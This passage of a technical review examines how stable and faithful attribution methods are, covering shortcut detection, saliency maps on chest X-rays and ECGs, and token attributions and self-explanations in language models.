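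They then compared each saliency map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM for X-rays that contain the tag.

| Explainer | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model did not. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the model depended on it. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly at revealing it.

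An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of these X-rays would not reveal the problem. They compared maps from the two kinds of model, but such a comparison needs a baseline from pairs of normal models, because retraining alone can change a map.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measure and the conclusion. On simple images of shapes, an ideal heatmap scored 1.00 on the measure for known shortcuts, but pure noise scored 0.97. They instead trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of model it came from. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut. For images from the shortcut's class that did not contain the shortcut, it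 was right 84% to 90% of the time.

The heatmaps therefore contained information that people often could not see. But the classifier learned from models with that shortcut, so an auditor would have to suspect the shortcut before training such a classifier.

### Shortcuts and eye-catching features

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions respond to a shortcut or just to anything conspicuous. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, and trained networks to tell the animals apart. The networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common for both animals, which shows that they had used it. They also trained networks with the watermark on half of each group, and others with no watermarks.

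Five explainers gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average part of the image, whether the network had been trained with informative watermarks, uninformative watermarks or no watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector also gave the watermarked area high importance.

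The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a model trained with a white square in the corner of its automobile pictures. The model classified 98% of images correctly with the square and 63% without it. On images with the square, the highest point of the plain gradient map was in that corner 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's was there every time. For a model trained without the square, the peak was rarely there. For the model trained with it, Grad-CAM also peaked in the corner on 92% of clean images, so it could reveal the shortcut even when the square was absent.

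The shortcut in the textbook was probably much stronger, and Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM. Attributions may therefore reveal a shortcut that dominates a model but fail to distinguish a weaker one from other conspicuous features. In either case, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that the model relies on it without a comparison model that does not use the watermark.

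Newer tests include a comparison. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained models with a shortcut at four different rates, and its method gave less importance to genuine concepts as the models relied more on the shortcut. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) compared attributions with those for ordinary inputs in models that combine images and text. It flagged every image shortcut it tested and 73.8% of text shortcuts with no false alarms, but each test group had at most 15 inputs.

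For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants words, verifies that the model uses them and checks whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. Known edits to the text can also test attributions to features inside a language model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SHAP identified the features affected by inserted text with an AUC of 0.79, but for removed text its AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

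### AXE and concealed features

A bank cannot plant an answer in a model it has already trained. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, offer a test called AXE, which checks whether an explanation's top features predict the model's own decisions:

1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest for an applicant.
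2. Find the applicants in the data with the most similar values for those features alone.
3. Predict that the model will treat this applicant as it treated most of them.
4. Repeat for every applicant, and report how often the prediction is right.

AXE uses only real rows of data, so it avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion tests create. Rawal and colleagues tried it on models that based their decisions on gender or race but caused LIME or SHAP to attribute those decisions to an unrelated feature. A good test should give a higher score to an explanation that identifies gender or race than to one that identifies the unrelated feature.

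AXE scored the correct explanation above the decoy in all ten combinations of dataset and model. A measure that perturbs the top feature and looks for a large change in output failed in three combinations, and one that perturbs the unimportant features and looks for a small change failed in seven. For one lending model, AXE scored the explanation that named gender at 1.00 and the decoy at 0.68, while the first perturbation measure scored the decoy higher. The perturbation measures were vulnerable because the models behaved differently on artificial inputs.

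This was an easy case for AXE because each model used a single feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, with one important feature in each.

A more basic limitation of AXE is that it uses only the model's predictions on the dataset, so if two models agree on every row, an explanation gets the same score for both. For example, if one uses income and the other uses a near-copy of it, AXE cannot determine which explanation belongs to which model. A decoy closely correlated with gender would therefore be much harder to expose than an unrelated one.

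### Stability and faithfulness together

No single test covers all four combinations of stability and faithfulness.

| Combination | Example | What the tests find |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and faithful | The gradient of a linear model, which always equals its weights | Passes reruns and small input changes, and changes when the weights do |
| Stable but unfaithful | An edge detector's outline of a dog | Passes reruns but fails model randomization |
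| Unstable but faithful | The gradient of the absolute-value function on either side of zero | Fails a test of small input changes, although it is correct at both points |
| Unstable and unfaithful | LIME with a narrow kernel and too few samples | Fails reruns on the same model |

Model randomization does not catch every stable but unfaithful attribution. SHAP with a K-Means background can pass because it is repeatable and depends on the model. Finding its error requires comparing its scores with those from the full background. An explanation that attributes a prediction to a decoy feature can pass for the same reason, but AXE may catch it. A noise map with a fixed seed stays the same across reruns, but a deletion test shows that it does no better than a random ranking.

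A faithful attribution can also describe a bad model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of a chest X-ray. The saliency maps correctly showed this reliance, but they displayed the markers the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. Recognising the markers as a shortcut took knowledge of radiology and where the images came from.

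## Saliency maps in medical imaging

Radiologists can mark where a disease appears on a scan, so researchers can compare saliency maps with expert judgement. Large public collections of X-rays let them repeat the comparison on thousands of patients. But a classifier may detect the disease from something in the image other than the area a radiologist marked.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). They then ran four tests on eight kinds of saliency map.

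The localization test compared each map with the area that radiologists had marked. A map passed if it did better than an average map, made by overlaying the marked areas from all the training and validation images. The maps also went through the model-randomization test. The repeatability test compared maps from two networks of the same design, trained separately, and the reproducibility test compared maps from networks of two different designs. Maps counted as repeatable or reproducible if their SSIM was above 0.5.

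Every method failed at least one test on each dataset. These are the results for pneumonia:

| Method | Localization | Randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass | pass |
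| Guided Backprop | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| XRAI | pass | fail | pass | pass |

XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. It was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.836 between the two networks' pneumonia maps, compared with 0.802 for two copies of RetinaNet, a network trained specifically to draw boxes around pneumonia. Yet XRAI failed the randomization test on both datasets. Its map from a fully random network resembled the original more closely than the maps of two different patients usually resemble each other.

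XRAI's use of regions may explain both results. If it takes the borders of its regions from the X-ray itself, any two networks will produce maps with the same borders, even if one has random weights. The model still affected XRAI's maps, which located pneumonia better with trained weights than with random ones. But its SSIM of 0.836 probably overstates how far the two trained networks agreed.

Guided Backprop passed the randomization test here, although it failed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The threshold for passing may explain the difference. A map passed if randomizing the model's weights changed it more than switching to another patient's X-ray would. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that mostly traces outlines produces similar maps for different patients, which makes the test easier to pass.

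The average map is the same for every patient and every network, so it is perfectly repeatable, yet it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods. RetinaNet did better than all eight. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend training a network to find the disease directly if doctors need to know where it is.

### Comparison with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but the highest point of its map fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

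A classifier can detect an object accurately even when its saliency map highlights somewhere else. The network detected support devices such as pacemakers and tubes with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's highest point was on the device only about 36% of the time. Comparing maps with outlines of the devices cannot show whether the network relied on something else, which the map showed correctly, or used the device and the map was wrong.

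The same ambiguity affects research on glaucoma, an eye disease that enlarges the cup, a hollow in the head of the optic nerve. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks on photographs of the eye, applied nine saliency methods and counted which areas ranked as most important across whole sets of images. The background was often among them, and the results generally disagreed with the criteria doctors use. Counting over whole sets avoids relying on a few striking examples, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement came from the networks or the maps.

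### How scoring rules change the result

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) shows that localization scores also depend on choices that papers often leave out. To compare a map with a radiologist's box, a researcher usually keeps the pixels above a threshold and draws a box around the largest connected patch. The usual score is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

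Qiu tested class activation mapping, a close relative of Grad-CAM, and found that its median box was 5.92 times the size of the radiologist's at the usual threshold of half the map's range. If a finding covers 100 squares of a grid and the model's box covers 592, including all 100, the score is only 100/592, or 0.17.

Raising the threshold to 0.7 shrank the median box to about twice the size of the radiologist's. The share of findings scoring at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share scoring at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%. The maps had not changed, so a paper could report either an improvement or a decline depending on which minimum score it used.

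Some scores divide the shared area by the area of the model's box alone. In the example, a box of ten squares anywhere inside the finding would get a perfect score of 1, although it misses 90% of the finding and its intersection over union is 0.1.

A map can also score well because a finding usually appears in the same place. The heart is near the middle of every chest X-ray, so a fixed box can locate an enlarged heart without any information from the model. To measure this effect, Qiu shifted each predicted box, placed it at random or moved it to the centre of the image, keeping its size the same. A method passed for a finding only if its boxes did significantly better than the best of these alternatives.

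Qiu excluded enlarged hearts because one of the alternatives succeeded every time on that finding. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM passed for only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the score. On a second dataset, they passed for two or three findings, while radiologists passed for four to seven.

Even the radiologists' results depended on which group's outlines Qiu treated as correct. When one group's outlines were the reference, the other group passed for seven of eight findings. This fell to four when the roles were reversed, because one group had drawn smaller outlines.

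### Why overlap is not faithfulness

Qiu also built PACE, a method whose maps match radiologists' boxes better but explain the classifier less well. PACE multiplies the classifier's map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels.

To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered one small patch of each X-ray at a time, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and calculated the rank correlation between those changes and each map.

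| Method | Share with overlap of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the effect of covering patches |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 53% | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 57% | 0.20 |
| PACE | 64% | 0.15 |

PACE is less faithful because its second map contains information that the classifier never used. That information helps locate disease but doesn't explain the classifier's prediction. PACE's better overlap also depended on how Qiu drew the boxes. With two other rules for turning maps into boxes, its share fell to 42% and 44%, below both other methods.

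In the brain-tumour experiment by Akter and colleagues, training for consistent heatmaps also improved their overlap with the tumour but did not clearly improve faithfulness. The training raised the share of scans in which the heatmap's highest point was inside the tumour from 27% to 36%.

For pituitary tumours, the original and retrained models were both over 94% accurate, but the map's highest point was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier research on the same dataset had shown that a model can predict tumour type from other information, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows. A map that misses the tumour could therefore be faithful to the model, although Akter and colleagues did not show that theirs was.

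Arun and colleagues give a similar example. A chest tube implies that a patient has a pneumothorax, so a network might learn to detect the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and get a poor localization score.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the tumour in 91% of scans. This makes the maps useful for pointing to tumours, but to show that the classifier relied on those areas, researchers would have to alter them in the scans and measure how its output changes.

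### Subtly altered X-rays

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, searched for tiny changes to chest X-rays that would affect either the prediction or the saliency map, but not both. They tested seven saliency methods on two networks.

In one experiment, researchers changed the networks' predictions while trying to preserve the saliency maps. The networks' AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, meaning they almost always ranked X-rays with a condition below those without it. But the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the old and new maps was at least 0.76 for every method. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67% to 2% with little change in the maps.

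Software usually scales each heatmap to its own highest value before displaying it, which may explain part of this. A map with values of 4, 2, 0 and 0 looks the same after scaling as one with values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, although the second contains half as much evidence for the disease. A doctor who sees only the scaled heatmap can't tell that the evidence has weakened.

The reverse experiment resembled Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment on photographs. The saliency maps moved towards an arbitrary target, a square in the top right corner of the image, while the AUC stayed at 0.88.

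For both experiments, Zhang and colleagues report the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map. It was at most 0.26 when they changed the predictions and 0.13 when they changed the maps. These values are low partly because they searched for images in which only one of the two changed. Like other worst-case searches, the experiments don't measure how often this happens on ordinary X-rays.

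The attack also worked to some extent on a commercial prototype whose internals the researchers could not see. They altered X-rays to fool their own networks, then tested the prototype on the altered images. Its average AUC fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its maps for the original and altered images stayed above 0.88.

Two physicians then tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs. One was right 121 times and the other 63 times, while guessing would give about 135 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard for experts to spot. They also suggest that experience helps, since the physician with the higher score had 15 years of experience.

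However, 121 is no better than guessing, and 63 is too far below 135 to be luck. If the physicians had to choose one image from every pair, the less experienced one could probably see a difference but usually mistook the original for the altered version. The scores may therefore understate how often the changes were visible.

### Heart traces

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 ECGs and nine diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they trained ten networks from different random starts, 90 in total. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

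The networks were similarly accurate, but their saliency maps often differed. For most methods, maps from networks with different seeds had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM was the least, at 0.29.

SmoothGrad also did best at identifying the parts of the ECG that affected the prediction. Arends and colleagues replaced the 30% of data points that each method ranked highest with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus random noise. The AUC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which is no better than chance, compared with about 0.75 for most methods and 0.92 for Grad-CAM.

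This test may favour SmoothGrad, whose noisy copies of the input help it find the points where adding noise does the most damage. But Grad-CAM's result is still poor, because the network barely relied on the points that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

In the model-randomization test, the correlation with the original map fell to nearly zero for most methods, but some correlation remained for SmoothGrad, plain gradients and Guided Backprop. This may be because even an untrained network responds strongly to the tall spike that every ECG has when the heart contracts. If so, some of SmoothGrad's consistency across seeds would also come from the shape of the heartbeat rather than from what the networks had learned. The researchers ran this test on only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

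These results nearly reverse those of Arun and colleagues, who found that SmoothGrad was the least repeatable of the eight methods they tested, with an SSIM of 0.27 on pneumonia and 0.18 on pneumothorax. The two studies used different measures, and SSIM gives low scores to grainy maps. Each ECG was also a single averaged heartbeat, so the main features were in similar places from one ECG to the next. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that was stable on one kind of data will be stable on another.

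### Detecting errors at a new hospital

Researchers often check heatmaps by asking clinicians whether they look plausible. In *PulmoX-Net*, for example, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray classifier and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. But the classifier had been right about all 100 X-rays, so the review can't show whether heatmaps for misclassified X-rays would have looked less plausible.

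In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients and from Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one of 12 findings. Of these, 41,760 were on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi.

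For 520 findings at Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. But a map that missed the exact location could still reveal an error, for example by highlighting the area outside the chest.

Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured how concentrated each map was on the chest. They divided the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so an evenly spread map scores 1. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the concentration is 1.5.

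Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags (reports that a finding is present) were wrong, depending on the network and hospital. The table shows how well two measures separated correct flags from wrong ones for DenseNet-121. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The confidence measure is the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
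| Concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding concentration to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The detector in the last row also used the agreement between predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the detector on NIH patients and applied it unchanged at the other hospitals. The results rule out a gain above 0.011 from adding concentration for both networks and all three hospitals.

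The maps passed the model-randomization test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. They failed to reveal errors because a network's confident false alarms usually occur when something in the chest looks like disease. The map then highlights the chest, as it would for a real finding.

Adding map concentration made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between concentration and correctness was the reverse of that at the NIH. At the NIH, once the detector accounted for confidence, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany wrong flags, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct ones. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change between the two hospitals, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

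Much of the reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts are always more concentrated than maps for lung lesions, but concentration is unrelated to errors within each finding. If 30% of heart flags and 50% of lesion flags are correct at one hospital, more concentrated maps will be wrong more often. If the figures at another hospital are 70% and 40%, more concentrated maps will be right more often. In the real data, too, concentration predicted errors at close to chance level within most findings at both the NIH and Hanoi.

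Differences in the labels may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false alarms were probably real findings that the labels had missed. The Hanoi labels came from the agreement of five radiologists.

Refitting the detector with labelled X-rays from each new hospital did not help it find wrong flags, but it did help it find some missed findings, with gains of 0.02 to 0.05.

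Concentration on the chest is a coarse measure, because a map that highlights the wrong lung scores the same as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist comparing the map with the X-ray might notice the mistake, but the study did not test this. It does show that a hospital can't treat a heatmap inside the chest as evidence that a finding is real.

### Exploration and monitoring

Arends and colleagues recommend using attribution maps as exploratory tools. A map can suggest which section of an ECG a network relies on, but not exactly which property of that section matters. If a map highlights the T wave, which appears as the heart recovers after each beat, the network could be using the wave's height, shape or timing. A researcher can change each property separately and see which change affects the prediction. The map is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because the experiment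 tests the suggestion.

Saliency maps may also help a hospital notice a change across many patients. Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings they could compare. The average over all findings hardly changed because the two hospitals had different mixes of findings, so a monitor should track each finding separately.

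Such a change is only a reason for the hospital to check a sample of labelled X-rays. It doesn't show that the network has become less accurate, and the transformer's maps became more concentrated at Stanford overall. Chapagai and colleagues advise using the labelled X-rays to reset the decision thresholds instead of calibrating a check based on heatmaps. With the thresholds chosen at the NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases there but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients with oedema well above most others.

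## Token attributions in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A token attribution is a score for how much a token contributed to the output. Researchers mostly use the same explainers for text as for tables and images, but with text the scores can change in additional ways.

The smallest possible change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a whole token, whereas a pixel can become just slightly brighter. Words also depend heavily on one another, so several of them often carry the same information. No token means "nothing here" in the way that a black pixel roughly does. A generative model, such as a chatbot, also writes a long answer one token at a time, usually choosing each token partly at random.

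### One prompt, several explanations

Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To compute Shapley values for "capital" and "France", an engineer must choose what replaces each word when it is removed. The table gives invented model scores for "Paris" when the removed words are replaced with either blanks or "president" and "Italy".

| Original words present | Score with blanks | Score with replacements |
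|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "capital" | 2 | 0 |
| Only "France" | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

With blanks, "capital" gets 3.5 and "France" gets 2.5. With replacements, the two scores swap. Paris is still a plausible answer after "The capital of" and a blank, but not after "The capital of Italy is".

Suppose the model splits "France" into two tokens, "Fr" and "ance", and neither helps without the other. With blanks, "capital" gets 3 and each piece gets 1.5. "France" now totals 3 and ties with "capital", although the sentence and the scores in the table have not changed.

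The engineer also has to choose which output to explain. *DePass* (2025) finds different attributions for "Paris" and for "known", another possible next word after this prompt. If the score for "known" were 1 whenever "capital" was present and 0 otherwise, "capital" would get an attribution of 1 and "France" would get 0.

### What an absent token looks like

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero baseline embedding for integrated gradients on text. It matches no real word, but they argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Other researchers use the padding token, which fills unused space after short texts, or the mask token, which some models are trained to treat as a missing word.

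*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline, because an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Integrated gradients multiplies by each word's distance from the baseline, so words close to it would tend to get low scores.

The baseline also determines what the token scores add up to. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a model's output was 0.05 for 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. Switching between these baselines would therefore change the sum of the scores by 0.75.

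Most chatbots have no mask token to mark missing input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained only to predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) recommends replacements that fit the context, such as "Sarah" for "Dave". Even for classifiers, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight versions of integrated gradients, one for each combination of two baselines, two output scales and two step counts.

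Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over all of them. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_t P(t\mid p_{-i})\,P(r\mid p_{i\to t})}$$

Here $P(t\mid p_{-i})$ is the model's probability for token $t$ at position $i$, given the rest of the prompt, and $p_{i\to t}$ is the prompt with $t$ at that position.

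This method can give low scores to pieces of words. If the model assigns a 99% probability to "ance" after "Fr", and no other token could produce the response, "ance" scores only $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. In the experiments, GPT-Neo split the word "Sentence" into two tokens and gave it a lower score than models that kept it whole. This is weak evidence that the split lowered the score, because the models differed in other ways too.

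Splitting words also makes sampling harder. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that very fine tokenization may limit how well TokenSHAP, a version of SHAP for prompts, can recover faithful scores.

### Long answers and random choices

To explain a whole answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

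where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. The method leaves punctuation in the prompt unscored to reduce noise.

Holding the answer fixed in this way removes the randomness of generation. If the model writes a new answer each time the explainer removes a word, chance affects every comparison. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that Shapley values can then lose some of their guaranteed properties. For example, two interchangeable words could get different scores. But an attribution for a fixed answer explains only that answer, and the same prompt may produce a different answer.

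### Classifiers that differ only in their seed

The first systematic evidence came from text classifiers that are small by current standards. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. They used four pretrained language models, including BERT, and four datasets, such as film reviews. For texts on which both classifiers agreed, they compared the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens. They also compared a trained classifier with an untrained one. These are the average Jaccard indices:

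| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An index of 0.56 means that the two lists share about 72% of their tokens, while random lists would have an index of about 0.14. The explanations agreed far more than chance, but gradient explanations agreed just as well with those from a classifier that had not been trained on the task. Some of that similarity is legitimate, because the untrained classifier kept its pretrained language model and only its final layers were random.

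Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may cause the disagreement. If several words in a review praise the film, a classifier can rely on any of them, just as a credit model can rely on income or debt ratio.

In the follow-up *More Than Words* (2021), sentence rankings were more stable than token rankings across initializations in 8 of 12 cases. Part of this advantage may be due to chance, because a text has fewer sentences than tokens, and two random picks from four sentences agree 25% of the time.

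### Two hundred versions of one news classifier

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news from opinion articles, changing only the random seed. The 100 most accurate versions had accuracies between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the tokens. This method uses no random sampling, so all the variation in the explanations came from training.

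The correlation between explanations from these 100 models was 0.15 for one short news text and 0.42 for another, even though all the models agreed on how to classify each text. In a separate example, the explanations for two seeds mostly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a third highlighted "parties", "government" and "the European Union". An explainer that leaves out punctuation would have hidden much of that difference. Logistic regression on 19 features of the text gave identical explanations every time, but it was only 88.9% accurate.

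In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared full fine-tuning with training only the final layers. They listed the seven highest-scoring words from each model's explanation of one short text. The lists from 100 models with only the final layers trained contained only ten different words, while those from the fully fine-tuned models included most of the words in the text.

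They recommend measuring stability as each explanation's correlation with the average explanation. This gives higher numbers than comparing models directly. If two models' explanations typically have a correlation of $r$, each has a correlation of about $\sqrt r$ with the average of many, so the 0.42 above would become about 0.65.

Stability also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained classifiers on ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable, and shuffling the words made them only slightly less so. When they replaced "James" with random words, only the absence of "John" distinguished the second class. For that class, the correlation with the average explanation fell to about 0.7, or roughly 0.5 between two models. An attribution cannot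 highlight a missing word, so its scores spread over words that matter little.

### Attention weights

Attention weights control how much information a model takes from each token as it processes the others. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews with five seeds and ranked tokens by the average attention they received. The full rankings were very similar, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.956, but 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Training for three times as long did not change that percentage.

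With only five models, one model that differs from the other four is enough to push a pair over the threshold. The 40% flip rate of "not" and "bad" could come from one such model.

When the researchers instead added random noise to the attention layers' weights, 88% of pairs were unstable. They interpret this as the full range of possible models, but this interpretation holds only if the noisy models work about as well as the original. They also caution that their theorem does not cover attention weights, which are not SHAP values.

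### Rephrasing and decoding settings

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested explanations of generative models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method combines attention, the curvature of the model's output and the effect of masking each token. To test the effect of rephrasing, they put sentences into the active and passive voice, matched the corresponding words and compared their importance rankings. HETA's rankings agreed more closely between the two versions than those of the other methods tested.

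Another test varied temperature and other decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. On Llama 3.1 70B, HETA's scores on three quality measures changed by at most 0.8%, compared with 2.1% to 3.4% for nine other methods. However, an explainer can get the same score while ranking the tokens differently, so these results do not show that the explanations stayed the same.

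The percentages also favour HETA because its scores were much higher to begin with. On one measure, integrated gradients scored 0.13 on each of three datasets, so its 2.7% change is about 0.004 points. HETA scored at least 3.7, so its 0.6% change is at least 0.02 points.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) found a larger effect of paraphrasing in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. They trained a separate model to find which of a user's messages led a chatbot to give an unsafe response. The model's F1 score is 100 only if it flags every relevant message and no others. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered this score from 61.9 to 46.9. The F1 score for finding shorter passages within messages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

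The passage score is less informative than it looks, because a version with no training in finding evidence still scored 58.3 on passages, compared with 6.8 on messages. The 15-point drop measures lost accuracy, not how often the flagged messages changed. The researchers had labelled a message as relevant if replacing it made the original chatbot's response safer. A paraphrased conversation might affect the chatbot differently, so some labels may have become wrong.

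### Asking the model

A user can also ask a chatbot which words mattered. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with the effect of deleting words. They tested two Qwen-3.5 and two Gemma-3 models and identified words whose removal changed the most likely next token. Depending on the model and dataset, the models answered that removal would not matter for 10.7% to 79.7% of these words. The larger model in each family was usually no better.

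Many of these words may change the prediction only when the top candidates are nearly tied. In one example, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant" became the top prediction at 12.1%. Human annotators agreed that 87% of a sample of denied words were superfluous to the reasoning. The models may therefore have judged the words' relevance correctly but failed to predict their effect.

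This experiment tests faithfulness. There is less evidence on stability, but it is unfavourable. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models decided whether two database records referred to the same thing and then scored the fields that mattered. The scoring procedure that Llama 3.1 8B reported changed from one record to the next, and included word similarity, a variant of LIME or SHAP, and zeros for every field. None of the three models tested, which included Claude and ChatGPT-5, actually ran a formal attribution algorithm.

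### Which kind of attribution is most stable

When the model, prompt and answer are fixed, attention weights and the scores from deleting one word at a time are as repeatable as gradients. Kernel SHAP scores vary between runs, as they do for tabular data. The model's own explanation of its answer can also vary if its wording is sampled.

Zafar and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison across training seeds, because they applied several explainers to the same classifiers. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were slightly more stable than Kernel SHAP, and integrated gradients was the least stable. The attention result of 0.956 is a rank correlation for one small model, so it can't be compared with a Jaccard index. No comparable figure exists for the explanations that models generate of their own outputs.

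### From small classifiers to large models

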